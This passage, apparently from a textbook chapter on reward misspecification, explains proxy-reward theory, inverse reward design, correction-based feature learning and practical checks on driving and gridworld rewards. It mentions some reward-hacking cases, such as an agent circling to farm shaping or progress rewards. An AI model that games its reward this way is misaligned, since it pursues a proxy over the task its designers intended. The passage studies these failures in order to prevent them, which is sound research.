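The bound is useful only if the residual is small in every state. Suppose the features omit lava, and each step in lava lowers the reward by 1. Then ‖ε‖∞ is 1 and the bound is 200, the full difference between the best and worst possible returns. The actual loss could still be zero, because it depends on how often the learner enters lava compared with the expert.

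### When the loss has no limit

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion. In its model, the state of the world is a list of attributes, and a person's utility U rises with each of them. Resources are limited, so only states with C ≤ 0 are possible, where C is a function that also rises with every attribute. Each attribute has a minimum value. The designer gives the robot a proxy that rises with some of the attributes and ignores the rest. The robot then changes the world until the proxy reaches its maximum, or forever if there is no maximum.

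If the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the robot could lower an omitted attribute slightly, use the freed resources to raise one that the proxy includes, and score higher. That lowest value may still be tolerable.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of these four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Ad revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers included only ad revenue and engagement quality in the proxy.

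Suppose the two measured attributes start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16. As the system shifts resources towards the proxy, the total rises to 20, when all four attributes are at 5, and then falls. If no attribute can go below zero, the total ends at 14.1, with the measured attributes at 7.07 each and the other two at 0.

The loss is modest here because the floor is at zero. For lower floors, the researchers prove a stronger theorem. For any level of utility, however bad, optimising the proxy eventually pushes utility to that level or below if the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. This holds for every incomplete proxy if and only if, for each utility level u, the set of possible states with utility of at least u is compact. Loosely, the condition means that any state far enough away, in any direction, is either impossible or worse than u.

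In an invented example, speed and care each have a normal level of 0, and limited time means that speed + care ≤ 0. True utility is 2 − exp(−speed) − exp(−care), so each extra unit of either is worth less than the one before. The proxy measures only speed.

| Speed (the proxy) | Care | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | −1.1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | −1.1 |
| 3 | −3 | −18.1 |
| 5 | −5 | −146.4 |

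The first unit of speed is an improvement, and any further increase does harm. If care couldn't fall below −1, the damage would stop at −1.1. Utility here is the sum of a function of speed and a function of care, so it passes the coin-flip test for additivity, but passing that test doesn't protect against leaving one of the two features out.

If utility is a weighted sum of the raw attributes, the weights determine whether the owner gains or loses. With the same time limit, a robot that trades care for speed makes the owner better off indefinitely if utility is 2 × speed + care, and worse off indefinitely if utility is speed + 2 × care.

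### Why both results hold

Abbeel and Ng's bound assumes that the missing part is limited in size in every state, whereas in the table care can keep falling, and each further drop does more harm than the last. The same argument shows that, under this limit, even an agent with no expert to follow falls short of the best possible policy by at most 2‖ε‖∞ / (1 − γ) if it maximises w* · φ.

Whether the agent imitates someone or optimises freely matters more when the missing part of the reward is large. Suppose the delivery robot's reward includes minutes but omits breakages. A robot trained to save time will rush and break things, because careful handling doesn't increase its reward. If the robot is instead trained to match an expert who takes 30 minutes, it gains nothing by rushing, and those 30 minutes include the time the expert spends handling the parcels carefully.

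However, imitating the expert doesn't guarantee that the robot will drive carefully. It could also match the expert's average by driving recklessly for 15 minutes and then waiting outside the customer's door for another 15. Matching the listed features removes the incentive to sacrifice the missing one, but gives the robot no incentive to protect it.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse two ways to get value from an incomplete proxy, one of which is to have the robot hold every omitted attribute constant. The designer can then choose a proxy for which every gain is a real gain. This is difficult because there are many omitted attributes and nobody has listed them.

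Alternatively, the designer can keep changing the proxy. The designer rewards the attributes that currently add the most utility for the resources they use, and updates the proxy before that ranking changes. In the table, the designer would reward speed at the start, when care is plentiful, and stop the robot at zero, where the two matter equally. The guarantee requires a robot that changes the world slowly and wastes nothing. A wasteful robot could destroy a great deal of care for a tiny gain in speed, and the designer's best choice against the worst such robot is to switch it off immediately.

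### Treating a written reward as evidence

A robot can be more selective about when to be cautious if it knows which situations the designer had in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, and as good evidence only for the environments the designer considered.

In one example, an engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests her reward function on maps that contain only dirt, grass and targets. The robot later encounters lava, which she never thought to penalise, and if it optimises her reward exactly as written, it drives straight through.

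Let w̃ be the weights she wrote, w* the true weights, and φ̃ the average feature totals that the robot collects on her original maps when it follows w̃. The model assumes that she is likely to write weights that lead to truly good behaviour on those maps:

P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp( β w* · φ̃ )

A higher β means a more skilled designer. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible set of true weights:

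P(w* | w̃) ∝ P(w*) × exp( β w* · φ̃ ) / Z(w*)

Here P(w*) is the robot's prior, before it sees the written reward, and Z(w*) sums the same exponential over all the rewards the engineer could have written. Calculating Z exactly would require solving a planning problem for each of those rewards, so the researchers approximate it. One approximation is to treat the written reward as if it were β demonstrations with feature totals φ̃, and run maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning on them.

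The original maps contain no lava, so the lava total in φ̃ is zero and the lava weight affects neither the exponential nor Z. If the robot's initial assumptions about lava and the other terrains were independent, seeing the reward doesn't change its beliefs about lava. It does learn a good deal about grass, because the engineer's reward affected how much grass the robot crossed.

The robot still has to act on this uncertainty. Suppose each step costs 1 and three values for the lava weight are equally plausible:

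| Route | Steps | Lava cells | Return at lava weight −10 | At 0 | At +10 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 6 | 1 | −16 | −6 | 4 | −16 |
| Detour | 10 | 0 | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 |

The straight route has an average return of −6, so a robot that maximises the average drives into the lava even though it has estimated its uncertainty. A robot that maximises the worst case takes the detour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that it would also take a detour around a pot of gold if gold had been missing from the original maps. They expect the robot will need to ask the designer follow-up questions.

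Adding a constant to a feature doesn't affect the choices of a robot that maximises an average, but it can change the choices of one that plans for the worst case. The researchers therefore measured rewards relative to a reference point. Of the three reference points they tried, the average feature totals from the original maps worked best.

The same method guards against features that agree in training but differ later. In another test, two sensors identified the terrain correctly on the original maps. When lava was introduced, one sensor classified it as a target and the other as grass. The original maps gave no reason to trust either sensor over the other, so the cautious robot went to a target that both sensors classified as a target.

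In simulations on maps with 5% lava, robots using inverse reward design entered lava less often than robots that took the written reward literally. A harder version had no feature for lava, only 50 raw measurements of each cell. The method still worked well when the written reward was a weighted sum of those measurements, because weights that penalised lava's unusual readings would have produced the same behaviour on the original maps. Both kinds of robot did worse when a classifier first labelled every cell as dirt, grass or target. The literal robot did worse because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as a target. Inverse reward design did worse because the written reward now applied to the labels, which are not a weighted sum of the raw measurements, so the method had to find weights on the measurements that matched the robot's behaviour and also estimate their uncertainty.

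In all these tests, lava affected the robot's readings in some way. If lava and dirt gave identical readings, the robot couldn't tell them apart and would have no basis for caution. The researchers also note that the method works only if at least one of the candidate weighted sums is close to the true reward. If the features were the red, green and blue values of each terrain's colour, probably no weighted sum would be close.

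### One reward for each environment

Writing a single reward that works everywhere is frustrating, because a change that fixes the behaviour in one environment often breaks it in another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let the designer write a separate reward for each environment. They then combine the rewards by multiplying the evidence from each:

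P(w* | all N rewards) ∝ P(w*) × P(w̃₁ | w*) × … × P(w̃_N | w*)

The designer can ignore any feature that an environment lacks. On a map without gravel, the weight on gravel doesn't affect the robot's path, so it doesn't affect the combined result either. Evidence about gravel comes only from maps that have it.

Ratner and colleagues tested this with people recruited online, who adjusted weights with sliders until a robot followed a path they had been shown. In one study, 30 people worked on five grid maps. In another, 60 people set four weights for a simulated robot arm, which had to keep suitable distances from a table, a vase, and a person's head and torso. Each participant also tried the usual method of writing one reward for all the environments.

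Averaged over the two studies, designing separate rewards took 51.4% less time than designing a single reward, and participants rated it 84.6% higher for ease of use. Regret, the true reward lost compared with the best possible path, was 69.8% lower in new environments. The combined reward still had lower regret even when the researchers applied the same inference to the single reward, so the benefit didn't come from the inference alone.

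Follow-up studies on a wider range of grid maps found smaller gains, with time falling by 25.7% and regret by 43.6%. Separate rewards helped most when each map had three or four of the five terrain types. With two, the trade-offs were trivial under either method, and with all five, the designer had to consider every type at once anyway. The time saving was significant with five maps but not with three, seven or nine.

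Because participants copied a given path, the studies don't show how well people can write rewards for their own preferences. The method also can't help with a feature that is absent from every map. Ratner and colleagues' robot plans with the average of the plausible weights, so, unlike the cautious robot, it might well drive into lava.

### Noticing that no weights explain a correction

Once a robot works near people, their corrections provide evidence that its features are incomplete. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, describe a robot arm carrying a cup. A woman pushes the arm away because it is too close to her. The robot's features include the cup's distance from the table but not its distance from her. Her push happens to lower the cup, so the robot infers that she wants it nearer the table and carries it lower from then on.

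The direction of the push could have prevented this mistake. Someone who wanted the cup lower would have pushed straight down, but she pushed mostly sideways. The robot can therefore compare the actual push, u, with u*, the gentlest push that would have caused the same change in the features it knows about. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, turn the comparison into a measure of confidence:

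β̂ = k / ( 2λ ( ‖u‖² − ‖u*‖² ) )

Here k is the number of joints the push acts on, ‖u‖² measures its effort, and λ sets how much people are assumed to mind effort. Suppose the arm has seven joints, λ is 1 and the push has an effort of 10. If the gentlest equivalent push has an effort of 9.5, β̂ is 7 / (2 × 0.5) = 7. If its effort is only 1, β̂ is 7 / (2 × 9) = 0.39.

This β means the same thing as in the Boltzmann model of behaviour. Most methods fix it in advance, but Bobu and colleagues estimate it because, if a person's behaviour looks irrational under every set of weights the robot can represent, the robot's features are probably inadequate.

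The robot then adjusts its weights in proportion to p, the estimated probability that its features explain the push:

new weights = old weights − α × p × (change in the features)

The weights apply to costs, and α sets the size of the adjustment. Suppose α is 0.05 and the push lowers the cup by 10 centimetres. The weight on distance from the table rises by 0.5 if p is 1 but by only 0.05 if p is 0.1, so in the second case the robot mostly ignores the push.

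To estimate p, the researchers asked 12 people to push a real seven-jointed arm once as it carried a cup, to correct its distance from the table, its distance from the person or the angle of the cup. They then varied which features the software included, so that the same recorded push was explainable in some cases and not in others. Confidence was significantly higher for explainable pushes (p-value = 0.0017). The unexplainable pushes still noticeably changed the features that were included, so a robot that learned from every push would have learned things people didn't intend to teach it.

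Twelve people then took part in a live test of four tasks. In two of them the arm carried the cup too high, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. For each fault, the robot's feature set included the relevant feature in one task but not in the other. Every participant used both the new method and a standard one that treats all corrections as equally reliable.

When the feature was missing, the new method had significantly lower regret (p = 0.001). When the feature was present, the method's extra caution made no significant difference to regret (p = 0.9991). Participants also reported less unintended learning with the new method (p = 0.0046), but their ratings of how well the robot completed the task and understood what they wanted did not differ significantly. The similar ratings make sense, because a robot that ignores a push about the cup's angle still holds the cup at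 the wrong angle.

The 2020 paper also applies the idea to full demonstrations, which exposed some weaknesses. Twelve people guided the arm from a shelf to a table while keeping the cup away from their bodies, a feature the robot lacked. From one starting position, the robot correctly had low confidence in every set of weights. From another, some of the paths that avoided the person also avoided a laptop, which was among the robot's known features. For those paths, the robot confidently concluded that the person was trying to avoid the laptop.

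The opposite error occurred when people tried to keep the cup close to the table, a feature the robot did have. The best way to minimise the total distance is to drop the cup to table height at once and keep it there, but most people lowered it gradually. The robot therefore had low confidence when given a single demonstration, and needed all 12 to identify the right feature clearly. Low confidence can mean that a feature is missing or that the robot has a poor model of how people move, and the method can't distinguish the two. A longer list of features also makes a missing one harder to detect, because some combination of weights will fit almost any single demonstration.

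### Adding the missing feature

Sometimes the feature is on the list but the person's teaching didn't cover it. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) distinguishes a feature that a person doesn't care about from one they weren't paying attention to. The two can look the same in demonstrations, so the robot explains in words what it has inferred the person wants, which prompts them to give more demonstrations if the inference is wrong. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) instead fills such gaps by asking the person to choose between outcomes. Its candidate features can come from a designer, data or a language model, but the method assumes the list already exists.

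If the feature isn't on the list, a person can teach it directly. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020) introduced the feature trace, in which the person moves the robot from a state where the feature is strong to one where it is weak, so that the feature declines throughout the movement. To teach closeness to a laptop, they hold the robot's arm above the laptop and then draw it away. This is easier than giving a number for each state, which would be tedious, and people are unreliable at giving precise numbers.

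The robot needs only the order of the states along the trace. A trace of 20 states gives 190 pairs in which the earlier state should have at least as high a value as the later one, and the robot learns the feature by fitting a function to these comparisons. It can then find the feature's weight from demonstrations or corrections as usual. When the robot has low confidence in a correction, it makes sense to ask for traces, because the person has just tried to fix something and presumably knows what it was.

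In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) found that a physical robot arm could learn features close to the true ones from traces. Learning the features first also produced rewards that transferred better to new situations than training a neural network on the raw state from demonstrations. Non-experts could teach usable features too, although that study was run in an online simulation because of the pandemic. When novices taught every feature this way, the advantage over the neural network was less clear. Some features are also awkward to trace. Moving away from a laptop is easy to demonstrate, but a gradual decline in "slowing down near objects" is harder.

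Language can convey such a feature in a sentence. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents FLEX, which uses a language model to edit the list of features after a spoken or written correction. If someone says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", FLEX makes up to three changes in order:

1. It checks whether the current features cover the complaint. If they don't, the language model names a new one, distance from the laptop, and writes code to calculate it.
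2. It infers the broader intention and widens the feature to cover all electronics.
3. It goes through the list and removes features that no longer seem relevant, such as distance from a bowl.

The robot then learns the weights from demonstrations, using the maximum-entropy method. The features come from language because a demonstrated path that avoids the laptop could have many explanations, while the reason is explicit in the sentence.

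The researchers compared FLEX with other methods on small grid maps, using a score from 0 for the worst possible path to 1 for the best. ALGAE, an earlier method that can only add features, scored 1.00 when the correction required only a new feature, but 0.59 when the robot needed to broaden an existing one. FLEX consistently earned higher rewards than the alternatives on the grid maps, on a simulated arm and in a study with real people's corrections. All the experiments used GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, so current models might propose better features.

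If FLEX wrongly removes a feature, that feature becomes an omitted attribute, which the robot will sacrifice whenever doing so improves the others. Adding an unnecessary feature doesn't carry this risk, because its weight can be near zero. FLEX also relies on the person to notice what is wrong and say so, and people won't report damage they can't see, such as slow wear on the robot's joints.

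## Checking a written reward before trusting it

Most designers still check a reward the way Abbeel and Ng described in 2004, by training an agent on it and adjusting the reward until the behaviour looks right. Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 reinforcement learning experts for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), and 92% had designed their most recent reward by trial and error. Trial and error is slow, and an agent that behaves well in the designer's test may behave badly elsewhere. A designer can find many faults sooner by calculating the returns of a few imagined runs, which requires no training.

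### Thirty experts and four weights

Booth and colleagues asked 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning, more than half of them PhD students, to write a reward for a task called Hungry Thirsty. An agent moves around a small grid with some walls, food in one corner and water in another. It can move, eat or drink on each of its 200 steps. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, and it can eat only when it is at the food and not thirsty. It has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty on every step, and it stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. The goal is to spend as many steps as possible not hungry.

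The reward has just four weights, one for each combination of hunger and thirst:

| State | Reward that counts steps without hunger | One participant's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −1 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | 0.3 |
| Thirsty, not hungry | 1 | −0.35 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 |

The middle column gives the exact goal, and every available algorithm could learn from it. Even so, 97% of participants added hints about how to reach the goal, such as a reward for not being thirsty.

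The participant in the right-hand column ranked the four states from best to worst and gave each a number to match. Most of the experts (83%) reasoned this way. The ranking is plausible, but an agent adds up its rewards over the whole run, so its total depends on how long it can stay in each state. An agent that never leaves the water earns 0.3 on most steps. Even if it is thirsty on one step in ten, it averages 0.9 × 0.3 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.17 per step.

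Now suppose the food is nine steps away, the longest distance on the smaller of the two grids in the study. A lucky agent walks there without getting thirsty, eats for about ten steps until it does, and walks back:

9 × 0.3 + 10 × 1 − 9 × 1 = 3.7

This trip takes 28 steps, so the agent averages 0.13 per step, less than it would earn by staying put. The best policy under this reward is to drink water forever and never eat. Only 30% of the experts mentioned that rewards accumulate.

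The researchers tested each submitted reward by calculating its best policy for every placement of the food and water, then counting how many hunger-free steps that policy achieved. When the food and water were close together, 83% of the experts' rewards led to the right behaviour. When they were as far apart as possible, only 47% did, and the other 53% failed to express the task. A designer who tested only the easy layouts would have missed many of these failures.

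The participants had an hour. The first 12 worked on a larger grid, which proved difficult, and only 4 of them wrote a reward that worked in the hardest layout, compared with 10 of the 18 who had the smaller grid. The failure rate would probably differ with more time or another task, but this task was tiny, and the participants had only four numbers to choose.

### Rewards that suit one algorithm

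Trial and error can also overfit a reward to the algorithm the designer is using. To check for this, Booth and colleagues trained new agents on every reward each participant had tried, using three standard algorithms. They counted a participant as overfitting if any discarded reward beat the final one by at least 20,000 hunger-free steps over 5,000 training episodes on any of the algorithms.

Of the 22 people who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easiest layout, 15 (68%) overfitted by this measure. The threshold is fairly low, at 4 steps in an episode of 200, and each participant had several chances to cross it. But some of the gaps were very large. With one algorithm, a reward that a participant discarded gave 138,092 hunger-free steps, and the one they submitted gave 1,031.

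A larger experiment without participants compared 5,196 rewards for the same task. A reward's performance under one discount factor or learning rate barely predicted its performance under another. For example, one reward gave 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. It produced about 47 hunger-free steps an episode with a discount factor of 0.8, but about 6 with 0.99. These figures include the early episodes of training, so a correct reward that is slow to learn from can score as badly as a wrong one.

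Overfitting also makes comparisons between algorithms unfair. If a researcher tunes a reward until algorithm A does well and then tests algorithm B with the same reward, A has an advantage unrelated to its quality.

### Eight checks

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) proposes eight checks that a designer can make on a reward, most of them without training an agent. A reward that fails any of the first four has a fault, while failing any of the last four is a warning.

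| Check | Sign of trouble | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | The reward pays for a way of behaving instead of an outcome | Remove the hints, or keep them separate and use a safe method |
| 2. Order of preference | People agree that one run is better, but the other has the higher return | Change the reward until the order matches |
| 3. Risk | Taking a gamble has a higher average return than refusing it, but people would refuse | Change the weights to match the risk people accept |
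| 4. Loopholes | A trained agent raises its return by doing something unwanted | Stop rewarding that behaviour |
| 5. Missing features | An outcome that people care about doesn't affect the reward | Add the feature |
| 6. Redundant features | Two features count the same outcome | Remove the overlap |
| 7. Trial and error | The designer changed the reward to help an agent learn | Change it only to measure outcomes better, or tune separate hints |
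| 8. Incomplete description | The designer hasn't written down the reward, the discount factor, the length of a step or what ends a run | Write down all four |

The researchers applied these checks to 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for self-driving cars, and studied ten of them in detail, mostly by writing to the authors. Thirteen of the 19 rewards contained hints about how to drive, such as to stay in the centre of the lane, overtake other vehicles or steer straight. Like the route planner's reward for avoiding traffic, such hints can backfire. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

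A genuine feature can also conflict with safety, since a car can save fuel by not accelerating out of danger. But people pay for fuel, so if the weights are right, an agent that trades some of one genuine feature for another improves the overall result. Collecting more of a hint can make the result worse. For example, one of the papers reports that its cars did not take the best line around a track, partly because the reward favored staying in the middle.

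To check for a loophole, the designer takes a run in which a trained agent did something unwanted, imagines the same run with that part removed, and compares the returns. If the original scores higher, the reward probably encourages the behaviour. A typical case is a car that drives in circles to collect a reward for progress repeatedly. Knox and colleagues found no blatant loopholes in the driving papers, perhaps because designers who worked by trial and error had already removed them.

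All eight research teams that described how they wrote their reward used trial and error. Only one of the ten papers studied in detail fully described its reward, discount factor, step length and end conditions. Redundant features are easy to overlook. For example, a penalty for collisions and a penalty for repair costs both count damage to the car, but removing the collision penalty would leave out injured people, and removing the repair penalty would leave out ordinary wear.

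Another quick test is to describe in words what the return measures. Two common rewards pass easily in Knox's lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*. If the reward is −1 for every step until the agent reaches its goal, the return is minus the time taken. If it is 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, the average return is the probability of winning. A similar-looking reward of 1 for every step towards the goal fails, because its return is the number of such steps. An agent can increase that number without limit by stepping back and forth, so it has a reason never to arrive.

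### A crash against a parked car

For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked, which anyone would judge the better outcome. Nine of the ten rewards contained enough detail to estimate both returns, and for seven of those nine the crash had the higher return.

A driving reward can score a crash above staying parked. In an example from Knox's slides, a car earns 1 for each step of progress and loses 1 for a crash, so a car that crashes after four steps of progress scores 3, while a parked car scores 0. A reward published in 2019 has the same problem. It subtracts 10 for a collision but gives 1 for every step at 80 kilometres an hour, so eleven steps at that speed outweigh a crash.

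In these papers, specialists published rewards with a fault that takes a few minutes of arithmetic to find. The papers described research prototypes, mostly in simulation, so the result doesn't show how rewards are designed for cars on public roads.

### How often may the car crash?

The two rewards that passed this test could still be far too tolerant of risk. The third check measures the tolerance with three outcomes: a bad one A, a safe one B and a good one C. As the continuity condition requires, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. If p is the probability of C in that gamble, then

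G(B) = p × G(C) + (1 − p) × G(A)

where G is the return. Knox and colleagues call p the indifference point. For driving, A is a crash halfway through the trip, B is staying parked and C is a successful trip.

Suppose success earns 100, staying parked earns 0, a crash earns −10 and a trip is 10 kilometres long. Then:

0 = 100p − 10(1 − p)

110p = 10

p = 1/11

So driving is as good as staying parked when the car succeeds on one trip in eleven and crashes on the other ten. The successful trip covers 10 kilometres and each crash covers 5, which makes 60 kilometres and ten crashes, or one crash every 6 kilometres. The general formula is:

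kilometres per crash = ( p / (1 − p) + 0.5 ) × length of a trip

When staying parked earns 0, p / (1 − p) is just the crash penalty divided by the reward for success. The same calculation with other penalties gives:

| Crash penalty | Driving beats parking if crashes are rarer than one every |
|---|---|
| 10 | 6 km |
| 1,000 | 105 km |
| 100,000 | 10,005 km |
| 10,000,000 | 1,000,005 km |

The designer needs a penalty of about 10 million to allow no more than one crash per million kilometres. Few people would guess a number that large, and the original penalty of 10 may not look wrong. It is much easier to say how often a car may crash than how many successful trips a crash is worth, and the formula converts one answer into the other.

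For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated how often American drivers have collisions that the police record. Under even the strictest of the nine rewards, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old and still be rated acceptable. The estimate for drunk teenagers is rough, because the researchers multiplied the ordinary teenage rate by 37, a published figure for the extra risk from alcohol. One of the nine rewards also came from a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. But a gap of 2,000 times is too large for errors of this kind to explain.

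The training software can undo a carefully chosen penalty. Knox's slides warn about clipping, in which an algorithm limits rewards to a fixed range to make learning more stable. Suppose the designer sets a penalty of 1,000,000 for a collision and a reward of 1 for arriving, and the algorithm clips rewards to between −1 and 1, which reduces the penalty to 1. For 10-kilometre trips, the crash rate at which driving scores the same as not driving rises from one every 10 million kilometres to one every 15 kilometres.

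Discounting has a similar effect. Driving software often makes ten decisions a second, and at that rate a discount factor of 0.99 removes 90% of a reward's value in about 23 seconds. A penalty of 10 million counts as about 24,000 if the crash is one minute away, and about 58 if it is two minutes away. Knox recommends defining tasks that have a definite end without a discount factor. The learning algorithm can still use one, as long as the designer judges the results by the undiscounted return.

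### When a heavy penalty stops learning

A common objection is that a realistic crash penalty would prevent the car from learning to drive. An untrained car might crash on half of its trips. With a reward of 100 for success and a penalty of 10 million for a crash, its average reward per trip would be about −5 million, so staying parked would be the better choice. The car would then get no practice and never improve.

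Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, and suggest starting with a policy that already drives reasonably well or adding temporary rewards that help the car learn. They also point out that no fixed penalty would solve the problem, because the right penalty for learning depends on how well the car currently drives. With a penalty of 50, the car that crashes on half its trips gets an average reward of 25 by driving, so it keeps practising. Once it crashes on only one trip in 1,000, the penalty can rise to almost 99,900 before parking becomes the better choice.

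The designer can therefore fix the true penalty at 10 million, begin training with a much smaller one and raise it in stages. The final policy is still judged by the true penalty. This answers the objection in principle, because it separates what the designer wants from what helps an agent learn it. In practice, a particular schedule may not work, since the car would still end up parked if the penalty rose faster than its driving improved.

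### Hints that don't change the goal

Reward shaping means adding extra rewards to help an agent learn. It can help when the true reward arrives only at the end of a long run, because an agent acting at random may never reach it. The risk is that the agent learns to collect the extra rewards instead of pursuing the true one. In a well-known 1998 case, Randløv and Alstrøm gave an agent extra rewards while it learned to ride a bicycle to a goal, and it rode in circles to collect them repeatedly.

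Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that can't cause this. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which might be a guess at how promising the state is. When an action a takes the agent from s to a new state s′, the shaped reward is:

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains when it moves to a state with a higher potential and pays the gain back when it returns. Over a run that never ends, the extra rewards add up to:

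[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

Every potential except the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. The remaining term depends only on the starting state, so every run from that state gains or loses the same amount and the runs' ranking doesn't change. If runs can end, the potential of the last state also remains, so the designer should set the potential to 0 for every state in which a run can end.

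Suppose a robot starts four steps from its goal, and the true reward is −1 per step with no discounting. One designer adds a bonus of 3 for each step closer. Another uses a potential of −3 times the distance to the goal, which also adds 3 for each step closer but subtracts 3 for each step back.

| Trip | Steps | True return | With the simple bonus | With the potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 4 | −4 | 8 | 8 |
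| One step back on the way | 6 | −6 | 9 | 6 |
| Ten steps back on the way | 24 | −24 | 18 | −12 |

The simple bonus makes the slowest trip the best. The potential adds 12 to every true return, so the direct trip still wins.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the reward, except multiplying every reward by the same positive number, can make a worse policy optimal in some environment. A designer who wants to make such a change needs to know more about the environment. Even adding a constant to every reward can be unsafe. If a designer adds 2 to a reward of −1 a step, the agent earns 1 a step and does best by never finishing. Adding a constant is harmless only when all possible runs from a state have the same length.

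Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* later explained why potentials are safe. It compared an agent that received the extra rewards with one that received only the true reward but used the potentials as its first estimates of how good its actions were. Both agents made the same updates throughout learning, so the potential acts as a first guess that experience can correct. A good guess saves time and a bad one can waste it, but neither changes the agent's goal.

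None of the eight closely studied driving papers that used shaping kept the hints separate from the true reward or discussed whether the hints were safe. Knox recommends writing the true reward first, putting any hints in a separate function and plotting both totals during training. If the shaped return keeps rising while the true return falls, the agent is pursuing the hints at the expense of the task.

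### Scoring a reward against people's choices

The crash test compares one pair of runs. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, extend the idea to many pairs and summarise the result in one number, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks pairs of runs, and a program checks whether the returns put each pair in the same order. The score is:

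σ = (P − Q) / √( (P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀) )

P is the number of pairs on which the person and the reward agree, and Q is the number on which they disagree. X₀ is the number of pairs that tie only under the reward, and Y₀ is the number that tie only for the person. A score of 1 means complete agreement, and −1 means complete disagreement.

Suppose a delivery robot's reward is −1 a minute and −10 for each broken item, and its manager, who thinks a broken item is as bad as 15 extra minutes, compares five pairs of trips:

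| First trip | Second trip | Manager prefers | Returns | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes, 0 broken | 30 minutes, 0 broken | First | −20 and −30 | Yes |
| 15 minutes, 1 broken | 15 minutes, 0 broken | Second | −25 and −15 | Yes |
| 15 minutes, 1 broken | 28 minutes, 0 broken | Second | −25 and −28 | No |
| 15 minutes, 1 broken | 40 minutes, 0 broken | First | −25 and −40 | Yes |
| 20 minutes, 2 broken | 30 minutes, 0 broken | Second | −40 and −30 | Yes |

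There are no ties, so the score is (4 − 1) / 5 = 0.6. If the designer raises the penalty for a breakage to 13, the third pair ties at −28 and the score becomes 4 / √(5 × 4) = 0.89. Any penalty between 13 and 25 gives a perfect score of 1.

A perfect score therefore doesn't mean that the weights are right. With a penalty of 24, the robot would refuse to break an item to save 20 minutes. The manager would accept that trade, but none of the five pairs tests it. The score also counts all disagreements equally. A reward that ranks 99 pairs correctly but puts a crash above a parked car in the hundredth scores 0.98, so a designer should read the list of disagreements as well as the score.

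The pairs can include gambles, so they can also test how the reward handles risk. Muslimani and colleagues give the example of a reward under which a successful drive earns 10, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. A gamble with a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of a crash has an average return of 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked, while most people would rank it below. The reward orders the other five of the six possible pairs correctly and scores 0.67.

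The score requires only a person's preferences, not a correct reward to compare against. Rescaling the reward doesn't change the score, and neither does potential-based shaping if the runs in each pair start in the same way. The choice of runs matters more, because similar runs can't reveal faults that appear only in other kinds of runs. The researchers suggest using runs from agents partly trained on different rewards, since these agents tend to behave differently. In Hungry Thirsty, scores based on 12 varied runs closely followed scores based on 1,200.

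### Does the score help designers?

In the 2025 study, 11 practitioners chose between pairs of ready-made rewards for Hungry Thirsty. They picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time when they saw only the rewards, 93% when they also saw the score, and 95% when they saw a chart of the rankings as well. They also found the task less demanding with the extra information.

This is good evidence that people can use the score, but the conditions were favourable. The "expert" preferences came from the task's true measure of success, so they contained no mistakes, and the score nearly gave participants the answer. Participants also only had to choose between two rewards, not write one, and several did perfectly well without the score.

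*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a second study, closer to real design work, in which 11 practitioners set eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that has to land between two flags. One of the researchers had watched 148 pairs of video clips and picked the better landing in each, and the participants saw 15 of these pairs. Everyone could see the returns their weights gave the runs. Six also saw the score, which updated whenever they changed a weight. The researchers then trained agents on each person's final reward and measured how often the agents landed on the pad.

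The average success rate was 0.63 for people who saw the score and 0.20 for those who didn't. The individual results show how few people these averages depend on:

| Group | Success rate for each participant's reward |
|---|---|
| With the score | 0, 0.17, 0.60, 0.99, 1.00, 1.00 |
| Without the score | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.99 |

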